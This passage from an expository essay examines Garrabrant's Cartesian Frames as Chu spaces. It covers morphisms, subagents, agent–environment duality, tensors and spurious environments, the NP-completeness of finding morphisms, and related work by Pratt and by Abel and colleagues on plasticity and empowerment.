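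Feferman found his proof by noticing that rows in flow formulas behave like statements that stay true when elements are added to a structure, while columns behave like statements that stay true when elements are removed. He therefore considered only morphisms that add rows and delete columns, and showed that any statement these morphisms preserve can be written as a flow formula. Garrabrant reads strength in essentially the same way, as having more options and facing fewer environments, but logicians had reached this idea without thinking about agents.

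Observability does carry over along some morphisms. Van Benthem remarked that if g reaches every row of D, then statements with "for every agent option" carry over too. *Properties preserved by classes of Chu transforms* makes this precise and adds the converse for first-order statements. For frames we can check it directly. Given any two options of D, pick options a₀ and a₁ of C that g sends to them. If C's agent has the option "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁", then g sends it to the corresponding option in D. g reaches every row in the morphism from C1 to R, and in the one from the student today to the student who knows her teacher. Ruling out an environment never takes away anything an agent could observe or ensure.

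van Benthem described his theorem as measuring how much, "or perhaps, what little", information passes between Chu spaces. For agents the amount is substantial but one-sided. The standard morphisms compare what agents can bring about more finely than lists of ensurable sets do, and Garrabrant didn't have to invent them. However, he wanted to derive an agent's inputs as well as its outputs, and the same morphisms are a poor guide to inputs.

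### Subagents

Garrabrant uses morphisms to define when one agent is a subagent of another. ⊥ is the frame whose agent picks the world, and the morphisms from a frame C to ⊥ correspond to the columns of C. C's agent is a subagent of D's if every such morphism factors through D.

*Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, a later post in the series, also gives a version of the definition that is easier to check. A morphism from D to ⊥ is a column f of D, and composing it with a morphism (g, h) from C to D gives the column h(f) of C. So C's agent is a subagent of D's exactly when, for every column e of C, there are a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a column f of D with h(f) = e. The morphism may differ from column to column. Garrabrant calls this the covering definition because the morphisms together have to cover all of C's columns.

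The agent that has committed to carrying an umbrella is a subagent of the agent of C1, because the morphism that keeps its one option and both kinds of weather covers both columns of its frame, rain and sun. The agent of C1 isn't a subagent of the committed agent. There is no morphism in that direction, because the committed agent can't ensure that it goes without an umbrella.

An agent can be weaker than another without being its subagent, because being a subagent also requires morphisms that cover every column of its frame. For example, there is a morphism from C1 to R, the frame in which it certainly rains, but no such morphism can cover C1's sun column, so C1's agent is weaker than R's but not a subagent of it. Similarly, the agent of the handshake frame H is not a subagent of the single cell's agent. The morphism from H to the single cell works only if the environment keeps its hand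 down, so it leaves the other column uncovered. In the opposite direction there is only one column to cover, so the single cell's agent is a subagent of H's agent. It is H's agent after committing not to offer a hand.

Garrabrant uses "subagent" for two relationships that people don't usually group together. A football player is a subagent of the team, and an agent that has made a commitment is a subagent of its earlier, freer self. He claims that these are best seen as one concept, though a later post distinguishes them formally. The player's environment has to include the teammates as well as the rival team and the referees, so the player's frame usually has many more columns than the team's. The definition has to allow several morphisms because each way the teammates might behave gives a different translation from the player's actions to the team's.

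A small example shows both relationships. Alice and Bob are choosing between cake and pie, and Alice is in charge. She can choose cake, choose pie, or leave the decision to Bob, who is part of her environment.

| Alice | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| cake | cake | cake |
| pie | pie | pie |
| leave it to Bob | cake | pie |

If we treat Alice and Bob as a single agent, that agent picks cake or pie. Its table has two rows and one column, which makes it ⊥ for a world that contains only the choice of dessert. Alice is a subagent of this team because one morphism covers the column in which Bob would choose cake, by mapping "leave it to Bob" to cake, and another covers the column in which he would choose pie.

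But the team is also a subagent of Alice. If Alice commits to not leaving the decision to Bob, she loses her third row. Her two columns are then identical, and deleting one leaves the team's table. So each agent is a subagent of the other, although the two frames are not biextensionally equivalent. Ordinary parts don't behave like this, since two things that are each part of the other are the same thing.

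Garrabrant compared the third row to a mixed strategy in game theory, in which a player lets chance decide between options. In this comparison, Bob is a random bit hidden from the environment. Garrabrant informally conjectured that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when adding and removing rows of roughly this sort can turn one frame into the other. For infinite frames, he gave a counterexample in which an agent can keep giving up its first remaining option forever.

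One of the two extreme cases also behaves oddly. Every agent is a subagent of the agent of ⊥, since any morphism to ⊥ factors through ⊥ itself. This is reasonable, because the agent of ⊥ can pick any world. The odd case is a frame with one agent option and no environment options. It has no columns to cover, so its agent is a subagent of every agent, even when there is no morphism from its frame to the other agent's frame.

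Category theory already had a standard notion of one object being part of another, called a subobject, but Garrabrant didn't use it, as a reader who knew category theory well pointed out in a comment on the post. For frames, a subobject comes from a single morphism that sends different agent options to different agent options and covers every column by itself. Any such morphism makes C's agent a subagent of D's, so the standard notion is stricter. It includes the agent that has committed to its umbrella but excludes Alice as a member of her team, because a morphism can't send three options to two without sending at least two of them to the same one, and it can use the team's one column to cover only one of hers. The reader thought Garrabrant's definition expressed what he wanted, and suggested that the standard notion might still be useful to him.

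The subagent definition therefore owes less to existing mathematics than its form suggests. Morphisms and ⊥ were already available, but the existing notion of a part covered commitment but not teams. Garrabrant had to find his own condition, which he stated in terms of maps.

### Changing the level of description

A morphism can compare two frames only if they are over the same set W, because its condition requires two worlds to be equal. To compare an agent in a detailed description with an agent in a rough one, we first have to express both in the same worlds. We can do this with a functor like the one that replaced the four umbrella worlds with wet and dry. Such a functor takes a function p from detailed worlds to rough ones and applies it to every cell of a table.

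Suppose we forget the weather in C1 and keep track only of whether the agent has an umbrella.

| C1 without the weather | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | umbrella | umbrella |
| n | none | none |

The columns are now duplicates. Deleting one leaves an agent that picks the world and an environment that does nothing, which is ⊥ again. If we forget the umbrella instead and keep the weather, both rows are "rain, sun", and deleting one leaves an agent with one option that controls nothing. So the same person making the same choice can appear to control everything or nothing, depending on which facts we keep.

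Dropping the weather from the description gives the agent no new power. The agent can ensure a set S in the rough description exactly when it could already ensure, in the detailed one, the set of worlds that p sends into S. For example, it already controlled whether it had an umbrella when the description included the weather.

Observation is again less well behaved, because an agent can observe something in a rough description that it can't observe in the original. In the original C1, the agent can't observe rain. In the version that keeps only the weather, the agent's choices make no difference, so it has a single option. Every conditional policy is then the same, and the agent observes everything, including rain.

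Because the functor keeps all the morphisms, an agent that is at least as strong as another in a detailed description remains so in every rougher one. Subagents also remain subagents, since the morphisms that covered the columns still cover them. But new morphisms can appear. There is none from C2 to C1 over the four umbrella worlds, but if we keep only whether the agent gets wet, the frames become equivalent, with morphisms both ways. So the lack of a morphism may be due to the agents themselves or only to how finely we have described their worlds, and someone with only the rough description can't rely on the comparisons it allows.

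### How hard it is to find a morphism

For the umbrella frames we could find the morphisms by hand. Garrabrant knew of no efficient method that works for all frames, and conjectured that deciding whether a morphism exists might be NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions we can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody seems to have published an answer, but the conjecture is true for finite tables, and the proof is short.

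Checking a proposed morphism is easy, since we only have to compare two cells for every pair of an option a and a column f, so the problem is in NP. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, we can encode three-colouring, a known NP-complete problem, as a question about morphisms. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and three-colouring is the problem of deciding whether every point can be given one of three colours so that joined points always differ.

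Given a graph with at least one point, let C have one row for each point, and let D have three rows for each point, one for each colour. We want g to colour the graph by sending each point to one of its own three rows. To force this, we add a column of names to each table. In C it contains each point's name, and in D it repeats that name in all three of the point's rows. No other column contains names, so h has to match these two columns, and g then has to send each point to a row with that point's name.

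The other columns ensure that the two ends of each line get different colours. For each line of the graph, D has one column, which shows the row's colour in the six rows belonging to the line's two ends and a blank in every other row. C has six columns for the same line, one for each way of giving its ends two different colours, with blanks for all the other points. The function h can match D's column to one of C's exactly when g assigns the two ends different colours. So a morphism from C to D exists exactly when three colours are enough for the graph. The worlds are the names, the colours and the blank, and the tables are small enough to write down quickly for any graph.

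Therefore, no fast method can work for all frames unless every problem in NP has one. The hard part is finding g. Once we have g, we can find h by reading off each column of D in the rows g(a) and looking for the same column in C. There are only 4² = 16 functions g to try from C1 to C2, but there are 30³⁰, or more than 10⁴⁴, between two frames with thirty options each. Frames get large quickly because each option is a whole policy. An agent that can see ten kinds of weather before deciding whether to take an umbrella has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options.

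It is much easier to compare only what two agents can ensure. D's agent can ensure everything that C's can exactly when, for each row of C, some row of D contains only worlds that also appear in that row of C. A computer can check this quickly, one pair of rows at a time, but the test doesn't distinguish C1 from L.

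## What is gained by treating agent and environment as duals?

The two functions in a morphism differ only in direction. Swapping the agent and the environment in every frame also swaps the two functions, which gives a morphism in the opposite direction. Garrabrant can therefore turn any definition or theorem about agents into one about environments. How useful the new statement is depends on what it means.

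### Transposing a frame

The dual of a frame C = (A, E, ·) is the frame C*, whose agent is E, whose environment is A, and whose cells contain the same worlds as before. As *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* points out, this just transposes the table, so that rows become columns. For C1, the umbrella frame without a window, the result is:

| C1* | u | n |
|---|---|---|
| r | ur | nr |
| s | us | ns |

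The weather is now the agent. Every world in row r is rainy and every world in row s is sunny, so the weather controls rain. It doesn't observe the umbrella, because that would require an option like "rain if there is an umbrella, otherwise shine", and C1* has no such row.

In a morphism (g, h) from C to D, the function h maps D's environment options to C's, which are the agent options of D* and C*. The function g maps C's agent options to D's, which are the environment options of C* and D*. So the functions in (h, g) go in the right directions for a morphism from D* to C*. The pair also satisfies the condition on worlds, which is the earlier equation a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f with each pair written in the opposite order. Transposing twice gives back the original frame. The category therefore has the same structure when all its arrows are reversed, a property mathematicians call self-duality.

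Because of self-duality, proving a theorem also proves its dual. We already know that if there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can ensure everything C's agent can. Applied to the transposed morphism, from D* to C*, this shows that C's environment can ensure everything D's environment can. For example, there is a morphism from C1 to R, the frame in which it certainly rains. R's weather can ensure rain, and so can C1's, which can also ensure sun. Garrabrant derives his theorem about products of frames from the one about sums in the same way. Self-duality often saves little work, though. We could have proved the result about environments directly in one line, since if column f of D lies inside S, so does column h(f) of C, because a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a.

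The symmetry between agent and environment comes from the way Chu spaces are built, not from a discovery about agency. Chu spaces are produced by a general method, the Chu construction, which Michael Barr and his student Po-Hsiang Chu devised to show that categories with a certain kind of duality are plentiful. On ordinary sets, replacing each set X with the set of functions from X to W reverses the direction of maps, but doing it twice doesn't lead back to X. With four worlds, a set of two elements becomes a set of 4² = 16 functions, and then a set of 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion. The Chu construction gives each set a partner from the start, so taking the dual only swaps the two. Pavlović (1997), in *Chu I*, proved that this is the universal way to turn a chosen object, here W, into the source of a duality. Any two things described with a Chu space are therefore dual.

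### Choice and uncertainty

If the environment is another person, the transposed table describes the same situation from that person's side. In the dessert example, Alice could choose cake, choose pie or leave the choice to Bob. Transposing her table gives Bob two rows, "cake, pie, cake" and "cake, pie, pie". Both rows contain both desserts, so Bob can't ensure either one, as we would expect with Alice in charge.

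When the columns stand for what the agent doesn't know, as they often do, Garrabrant writes that the duality swaps choice with uncertainty. It swaps the sense in which the agent could carry an umbrella with the sense in which it could rain, and the question "What will I do?" becomes "What game am I playing?" If probabilities are added, it also swaps a mixed strategy with a probabilistic belief about the environment. He warns that transposing "may be doing something weird" here, because "possible" may not mean the same thing for the agent as for the environment.

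The definitions still make sense if the columns represent the agent's uncertainty. "The environment can ensure S" means that some column lies entirely inside S, so for all the agent knows, S will happen whatever it does. "The environment controls S" means that the agent can't rule out either that S is bound to happen or that it is bound not to. Rain in C1 fits this description, which doesn't require the weather to decide anything.

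Observation is harder to translate. Suppose someone can't rule out that umbrellas attract rain or that they keep it away. Their table has the two columns of C1 plus the two columns of L, the earlier frame in which the weather depended on the umbrella. In the transposed table the weather can observe the umbrella, because every way it could respond is now a row. So "the weather observes the umbrella" means that the person hasn't ruled out any way the weather might depend on it. This describes the person's beliefs, and few people would have called it observation without the duality.

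Probabilities are one example of why Garrabrant's caution matters. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to take its umbrella can choose any odds for the toss, but it can't choose the odds of rain in the same way, even though the table represents both only as weights that sum to one.

### Matching pennies

Sometimes the agent can't guarantee an outcome and the environment can't guarantee its opposite, so swapping the two doesn't work like negation. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each lay down a coin without seeing the other's. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, so neither can guarantee a win.

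| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| heads | match | differ |
| tails | differ | match |

Every row and every column contains both outcomes, so neither player can ensure either one. The agent can't ensure a match because each of its options has a reply that spoils it, and the environment can't ensure that the coins differ because no single reply spoils both options. In general, we can only say that the two sides can't guarantee contradictory things, since a row entirely inside S and a column entirely outside S would share a cell.

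If the environment sees the agent's coin first, it gains two more columns, "copy" and "do the opposite", and can ensure either outcome. The stalemate therefore comes from hidden information. The same thing happens in C1, which becomes the table of matching pennies if we keep only whether the umbrella matches the weather. The window in C2 gives the agent control. We therefore have to use the columns to find what the environment can guarantee, because we can't infer it from what the agent is unable to do.

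### Commitments, assumptions and teams

An agent that has made a commitment and a member of a team are both subagents in Garrabrant's sense. *Cartesian Frames* distinguishes these two kinds of subagent, which behave differently when we transpose the table.

An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. In the paper's example, a driver can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road, and the weather may be rainy, cloudy or sunny. If she commits to avoiding the country road, she loses the row for that road and keeps all three weather columns.

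A multiplicative subagent is a member of a team. Suppose Ann chooses x, Ben chooses y, the weather is z, and x, y and z together determine which world results. As a team, Ann and Ben choose a pair (x, y) and face z. On her own, Ann chooses only x and faces a pair (y, z), because Ben is part of her environment.

The paper defines sub-environments by transposing, so C is a sub-environment of D if the agent of D* is a subagent of the agent of C*. For teams, this adds nothing new. When we move Ben out of the agent, the agent loses a member and the environment gains one. The environment is now a team made up of Ben and the weather, and the weather alone is a member of that team. The paper proves that multiplicative subagents and multiplicative sub-environments are always the same, so moving the boundary between agent and environment is a single operation that we can describe from either side.

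A commitment can produce a subagent without producing a sub-environment. The person who has committed to carrying an umbrella has a frame with the single row ur, us, and is an additive subagent of C1's agent. That frame would be a sub-environment of C1 only if the weather in C1* were a subagent of the weather facing the committed person. It isn't, because C1's weather may face someone without an umbrella, and the committed person's frame contains no such world.

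Assuming is the dual of committing. An agent commits by deleting rows, and we make an assumption about its environment by deleting columns, so assuming is formally the same as committing on the transposed table. If we delete the sunny column of C1, for instance, we get R. But an agent gives up options when it commits, whereas an assumption is made by whoever draws the table and can make the agent look more powerful even though the agent has given nothing up. In the version of C2 with a meteor, the agent controlled nothing. If we assume there is no meteor, that column disappears and the agent again controls whether its umbrella matches the weather, even though the assumption does nothing to prevent a meteor.

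Garrabrant's wording sometimes hides this difference. When a student in his example learns that her teacher is demanding, he describes her new frame as the old one with "an additional promise from the environment". But the teacher was already demanding and hadn't promised anything. The wording fits better when the environment contains people who can make promises, because when one person commits to something, the others can safely assume it.

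### Does an environment choose?

Rain has no aims and makes no choices, but its lack of aims doesn't rule out putting the weather in the agent's place. Frames describe options and not preferences, so a frame attributes no aims to the person with the umbrella either. *Cartesian Frames* contrasts its approach with social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, by saying that it works "at the level of actions instead of preferences".

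This reply addresses aims but not choice. The paper starts from an agent's free choice among its options. It also quotes the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for whom an act is a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". Carrying an umbrella is an act in this sense, but raining isn't. The paper calls the rows of the table acts and the columns states of the environment, so its interpretation of the table isn't symmetric even though its mathematics is.

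The symmetry also depends on the theory's limited scope. For future work, the authors propose adding probabilities to the environment's options to describe an agent that maximises expected utility. The columns would then have probabilities, while the rows would have expected values. Hutter's model also lost its symmetry when he introduced rewards. The duality therefore applies to studying what an agent could do, and is likely to break if the theory is extended to cover which options the agent should choose.

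### Pratt's mind and body

Twenty-five years before Garrabrant's posts, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt gave the two sides of a Chu space a philosophical meaning. His *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* (1995) used Chu spaces to defend Descartes's view that mind and body are distinct substances. Descartes thought the two interact in humans, and proposed that they do so in the brain's pineal gland. Critics objected that such different things could not affect each other. Malebranche answered that God arranges every apparent interaction, and Leibniz that mind and matter stay perfectly synchronized without interacting. Later philosophers mostly kept just one of the two substances.

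Pratt represents a body as a set of events and a mind as a set of states. In the simplest case, each cell records whether an event has already happened in a given state. A small example might look like this:

| State | Rain has fallen | The street has flooded |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | no | no |
| x₁ | yes | no |
| x₂ | yes | yes |

Each "yes" in the table can be read in two directions. The event affects the state, which is causation and runs forward in time. The mind infers from the state that the event happened, which is logic and runs backward. Transposing the table swaps mind and body. Pratt treats Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" as one such cell, with the thinker's state on one side and the event of his existence on the other. Since the inference runs backward in time, he suggests it should end in "I was".

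In Pratt's account, events interact directly only with states. He derives everything else from the table by an operation called residuation. One event comes before another if every state that records the later one also records the earlier one. The only state with a flood also has rain, so rain comes before the flood. Likewise, a mind can pass from one state to another if it forgets no event, so it can go from x₀ to x₁ to x₂ but not back. Descartes's contemporaries took it for granted that bodies act on bodies and thoughts on thoughts, and puzzled over how a body could act on a thought. Pratt instead treats the interaction between mind and body as basic and derives the other two from it.

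The derivation works, but I doubt it would have satisfied the critics. They wanted to know how there could be any interaction at all, and Pratt starts from a table that already contains the interaction. His notion of mind is also very thin, since he lets "scarecrows and everything else" have minds.

Pratt anticipated Garrabrant's worry about the word "possible". He calls events necessary, because they are all present together in the body, and states possible, because the mind is in only one at a time. He then describes what transposing does when Alice plays against Bob. Bob sees his possible states as options, of which he will take one, while Alice sees them as tricks and has to guard against all of them at once. This is the same swap of choice and uncertainty. But the symmetry fits Pratt's reading of it as mind and body just as well as Garrabrant's reading of it as agent and environment,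 so it is poor evidence for either.

### Plasticity and empowerment

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, found a similar symmetry without category theory. They start from a model related to Hutter's, in which the history so far determines only the probabilities of the next action and the next observation. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

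An agent's empowerment is the influence of its actions on what it later observes, and its plasticity is the influence of its observations on what it later does. To measure influence, the paper builds on directed information. For two sequences of signals X and Y, of length n, this is the sum over the steps i = 1, …, n of

I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the amount by which knowing X's signals so far reduces our uncertainty about Y's next signal, given that we already know Y's past signals. Abel and colleagues generalise the measure so that X and Y can cover different stretches of time. For one agent in one environment, empowerment is the directed information from actions to observations, and plasticity is the directed information from observations to actions. To measure potential influence, one can take the highest empowerment over a set of agents or the highest plasticity over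 a set of environments.

The main result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. The proof essentially consists of swapping the names "agent" and "environment". In a poker game between Alice and Bob, for instance, Bob's plasticity is Alice's empowerment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can choose from, and the more there is for Bob to respond to.

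They also prove that an agent can't maximise both quantities over the same stretch of time. In their example, a mouse moves along a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse can only react. At the other end the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new from it. This resembles Garrabrant's theorem that an agent can't both control and observe the same thing. But his definition has the odd consequence that an agent that always carries its umbrella observes everything. Their measure avoids this by assigning zero plasticity to an agent that always does the same thing.

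Treating agent and environment as duals also produces new theorems, as transposing does for frames. The paper shows that a deterministic environment leaves every agent with zero plasticity, because nothing the agent observes could have been otherwise. Swapping agent and environment in this theorem shows that a deterministic agent has zero empowerment, however much its actions matter. Lucas and Precup (2026) later gave an example in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*. They searched for the most plastic policy in a test world with two states and two actions, and found a deterministic policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and zero empowerment.

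Lucas and Precup's work also shows a limit of the symmetry. Existing methods make an agent more empowered by changing the agent. The mirror image of such a method would make an agent more plastic by changing its environment, but a designer can usually change only the agent. They therefore had to derive a new method, which solves a different kind of problem. Some deterministic policy always achieves the best value in their equation, while the most empowering policy in the same test world chooses partly at random. In a larger world with an orderly room and a room where every move has a random result, their agent headed for the random room.

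Garrabrant's difficulty with "possible" arises here too. Abel and colleagues ask what it means for an environment to have options, and suggest an answer based on Pearl's interventions, in which an experimenter changes the environment from outside. They also speculate that a system is an agent exactly when its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. By their mirror result, any environment that faces such an agent would then be an agent as well, so we can't use a fully symmetric theory to identify which side is the agent.

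The symmetry requires only that agent and environment be the same kind of mathematical object, such as the two index sets of a table or two functions on histories, so it doesn't need category theory. Category theory adds a way to reverse maps along with the tables, so that a definition made of maps, like the one for subagents, has a mirror image too. Abel and colleagues define no maps between agents, and their paper has no counterpart to sub-environments. But *Cartesian Frames* also defines additive and multiplicative subagents with plain sets and functions, and transposing the table gives their mirror images.

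## How much existing mathematics could be reused?

Chu spaces already had a duality and several ways of combining two tables into one. By 2020 mathematicians had studied them for about four decades. Logicians had used them to interpret linear logic, computer scientists such as Pratt to describe concurrent processes, and others had rewritten ordered sets, topological spaces and groups as tables of this kind.

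Linear logic treats each assumption as a resource to be used exactly once. A café that sells tea or coffee for one coin must be ready to serve either, but not both. Linear logic therefore splits the ordinary "and" into one for being ready to provide either thing and one for providing both at once. It also has two kinds of "or", and a negation that turns each "and" into an "or" and cancels itself when applied twice. Most categories lack the structure to interpret all of these. The Chu construction supplies it, with the transposed table as the negation.

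| Operation | An agent option is | An environment option is |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, C ⊕ D | an option of C's agent or of D's | a column of C and a column of D |
| Product, C & D | an option of C's agent and one of D's | a column of C or a column of D |
| Tensor, C ⊗ D | an option of C's agent and one of D's | a morphism from C to D* |
| Par, C ⅋ D | a morphism from C* to D | a column of C and a column of D |
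| Lollipop, C ⊸ D | a morphism from C to D | an option of C's agent and a column of D |

Not all of these operations were equally useful for agents. Garrabrant describes the lollipop as D with a C-shaped hole in it, like a football team missing one player, so the environment has to supply both that player and the opposing team. He included par mostly for completeness. It gives a degenerate table whenever anything about the world is settled outside both agents, and this is nearly always the case.

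### Sums and products

In a sum, the agent chooses which game to play. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives the example of Rebecca, who can think of herself as a chess player choosing an opening, or as someone about to put her plate down on the board and have lunch. The Rebecca who can do either is the sum of the other two, with all the chess options and all the lunch options. The environment must include a response for each game, so each of its columns is a pair of responses.

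In a product, the environment chooses the game and the agent can respond. For example, it certainly rains in the frame R and is certainly sunny in its counterpart, the sun frame. Each agent option in their product pairs an option for R with an option for the sun frame, and the environment has one column from each frame.

| R & sun frame | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| (u, u) | ur | us |
| (n, n) | nr | ns |
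| (u, n) | ur | ns |
| (n, u) | nr | us |

This is C2, with the pairs in place of "always carry", "never carry", "match the rain" and "match the sun".

The product of two frames is also their categorical product, so any frame with morphisms to both has exactly one matching morphism to the product. For example, C1 has morphisms to R and the sun frame, so it must have the morphism to C2 that we found by hand earlier. Since a morphism means that one agent is at least as strong as another, Garrabrant describes the product's agent as the strongest that is weaker than both. A sum is a coproduct, which is defined the same way but with the arrows reversed, so its agent is the weakest that is stronger than both.

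These properties save work because anything already proved about coproducts applies to agents. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, the fourth post, uses this to redefine control. Let 1ₛ be the frame whose agent has one option and whose environment picks any world in a set S. A morphism from 1ₛ to C sends the one option to some row a of C, and it must send each column e of C to the world a · e. That world has to be in S, so a morphism exists exactly when some row of C lies inside S, meaning that C's agent can ensure S.

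By the coproduct property, the sum of 1ₛ and the corresponding frame for the complement of S has a morphism to C exactly when both of its parts do. So the agent controls S exactly when this sum has a morphism to C. By the same reasoning, a product's agent can ensure exactly the sets that both of the original agents can ensure. In C2, those are the sets with at least one rainy world and one sunny one.

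### Alice, Bob and the button

The tensor is meant to describe two agents acting as a team, but the standard operation can give an unwanted result. Suppose Alice and Bob can each press a button, and the world records only whether the button was pressed. Bob is part of Alice's environment.

| Alice | Bob presses | Bob doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| press | pressed | pressed |
| don't | pressed | unpressed |

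Bob's table is the same with the names swapped. As a team, they have four options, one for each combination of their individual choices. What should the team's environment be?

It should contain whatever is left of the world once both people have joined the team. From Alice's point of view, Bob and this remainder together make up one column of her table. So the remainder must determine a function h that gives a column of Alice's table for each of Bob's options. From Bob's point of view, it must also determine a function g that gives a column of Bob's table for each of Alice's options. The two tables have to agree about what happens, so for every option a of Alice's and b of Bob's,

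a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a).

This is the condition for (g, h) to be a morphism from Alice's frame to the dual of Bob's, which is why the environment options of a tensor are morphisms.

There are four possible functions g and four possible functions h, so we have sixteen pairs to consider. Most of them fail.

If Alice presses, the entry in her table is "pressed" in every column. The entry in Bob's table must then be "pressed" even in the row where he doesn't press, which is true only in the column "Alice presses". So g has to send "press" to that column. By the same argument, h has to send Bob's "press" to the column "Bob presses".

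In the remaining case, neither of them presses. Alice's "don't" row and Bob's "don't" row must show the same world in the columns that h and g pick. Either both functions pick the column in which the other person doesn't press, and the world is "unpressed", or both pick the column in which the other person does, and the world is "pressed".

So two morphisms remain, and the team's table has two columns.

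| Team | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| both press | pressed | pressed |
| only Alice presses | pressed | pressed |
| only Bob presses | pressed | pressed |
| neither presses | unpressed | pressed |

In e₂ the button is pressed whatever Alice and Bob do. Three of the four rows are identical, and deleting two of them leaves one row that reads "pressed, pressed" and another that reads "unpressed, pressed". This is Alice's own table with the columns swapped. By this calculation, Alice and Bob together have the same power as Alice alone, and they can't keep the button unpressed even if both leave it alone.

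Adding people doesn't help. Tensors of equivalent frames are equivalent, and the team already has Alice's table, so adding a third person with the same table gives Alice's table again. Even a thousand people who all agreed to leave the button alone could not guarantee anything.

### Spurious environments

Garrabrant calls columns like e₂ spurious environments, but they are spurious only under our interpretation. If a third person could also reach the button, e₂ would be correct. Rohin Shah's summary of the series in the *Alignment Newsletter* illustrates this with a third player, Charlie, whose presence is consistent with both Alice's and Bob's tables. Each table specifies only that something in the environment might press the button, so a tensor includes every way the two tables could fit together.

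The problem disappears here if the worlds also record who pressed the button. Alice's table then distinguishes a press by Bob from a press by anyone else, only one morphism remains, and the team controls the button. So the answer depends on whether one forms the team before or after discarding that detail.

Garrabrant shows this with a vote. Jack, Kate and Luke each vote for or against a party, and the majority decides. When the worlds record every vote, the tensor of Jack's frame and Kate's has 256 candidate pairs of functions, and only two are morphisms. These correspond to Luke voting for and Luke voting against, as they should. When the worlds record only whether there is a party, the tensor has six distinct columns. Luke decides alone in two of them, Jack in one and Kate in one, and the majority decides in the other two. Jack and Kate are a majority, so they should be able to guarantee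 a party by both voting for it. They can't here, because Luke might decide alone and vote against it.

The six columns would fit a more unusual voting system, in which a coin toss decides whether the majority rules or one of the three becomes dictator. Once the votes are forgotten, Jack's table under that system is equivalent to his table under simple majority rule, and the same holds for Kate's. No operation that takes only those tables as input could distinguish the two systems. Sums and products don't have this problem, because combining two frames and then forgetting details gives the same table as forgetting the details first and then combining.

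But sums have spurious environments too. Suppose one agent has committed to carrying its umbrella and another has committed to leaving it at home. The sum of their frames should represent an agent that can do either, so we might expect the sum to be C1.

| Sum | r, r | s, s | r, s | s, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns | ns | nr |

The first two columns are those of C1, and the last two are those of L, the frame in which the weather depends on the umbrella. A sum lets the environment respond separately to each game, so the weather can depend on what the agent packs. In Garrabrant's own example, a prisoner's dilemma, the sum of Alice's two commitments is a game where Bob can copy her move or do the opposite, although he is supposed to move without seeing hers.

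He repaired both operations by allowing some columns to be deleted. A sub-tensor of two frames is their tensor with columns removed, provided that moving either teammate back into the environment still gives the other's original frame, up to duplicates. The button example has four choices of which columns to keep. Alice's table can't be recovered if we keep neither column or only e₂. We can keep both or only e₁, and with only e₁ the team controls the button.

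Similarly, restricting a sub-sum's table to either agent's options must give back that agent's original frame. Of the sixteen ways to choose columns from the umbrella sum, only the seven that keep all four worlds meet this condition. C1 and L are two of them.

A sum is a single frame, fixed up to isomorphism by its morphisms to other frames, whereas C and D can have several sub-sums. Choosing C1 over L requires the additional fact that umbrellas don't influence the weather, which the two committed frames don't contain. For some purposes, having several candidates doesn't matter. Garrabrant later defined an agent that has made a commitment as one that appears in some sub-sum equivalent to the larger agent's frame, and a member of a team as one that appears in some sub-tensor. These definitions require only that a suitable frame exist.

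The standard tensor also behaves sensibly when two agents overlap. Such agents could make contradictory choices for the part they share, so a team of them makes no sense, and the tensor has no columns. For example, combining C1 with itself gives no columns, because one copy of the agent could ensure that it has an umbrella while the other ensured that it doesn't.

### What had to be added

None of the five operations defines what an agent can control or observe. *Cartesian Frames* describes the theory as using the mathematics of Chu spaces to develop a calculus of sets of actions, but most of the vocabulary specific to actions was new, and Garrabrant had to define control, observation and subagents himself.

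Representing time required more new mathematics. A frame doesn't divide a situation into time steps, and an agent's option in a game of chess is a strategy for the whole game. If Alice plays White, she can't observe Bob's first move in this frame, because that would require options in which her own first move depends on his, and she moves before he does. But she knows his first move by the time she makes her second.

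Garrabrant's solution was an operation called externalising, which moves a chosen part of the agent into the environment. If we externalise Alice's first move, the remaining agent plays from the second move onwards and can observe Bob's first move. We can then externalise her second move, and so on. According to Shah, each frame in the resulting sequence belongs to a subagent of Alice, and each successive subagent controls fewer of her earlier moves and observes more of Bob's.

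Some of the new terms could be expressed in existing ones. Assuming that S holds means deleting every column that isn't wholly inside S, which is the same as taking the tensor with 1ₛ. The agent of 1ₛ has only one option, so it adds no choices to the team. Its environment contains only worlds in S, so columns that include worlds outside S can't be matched up. For instance, when S is rain, the tensor of C1 with 1ₛ is R.

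### Eight definitions of observability

The best case for reuse comes in the eleventh post, which gives eight definitions of what an agent can observe and proves them equivalent. Shah found this the most interesting part of the series. Eight slightly overstates the variety, since several of the definitions come in pairs, where one requires that a suitable decomposition exists and the other gives a way to construct it. But the definitions express different ideas, and C2 illustrates three of them well.

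The product definition splits the agent according to what it observes. C2 becomes R if we assume that it rains, and the sun frame if we assume that it is sunny. The product of these two frames gives back C2, so C2's agent can observe the weather. The product of the frames obtained from C1 in the same way is also C2, rather than C1, so C1's agent can't observe the weather.

The tensor definition describes the same agent as a team of two. One member decides what to do about the umbrella if it rains and has no influence if it is sunny, while the other decides only for sunny weather. Here is the first member's table, with the second member treated as part of the environment.

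| Rainy-day member | rain | sun, other takes umbrella | sun, other leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | ns |
| n | nr | us | ns |

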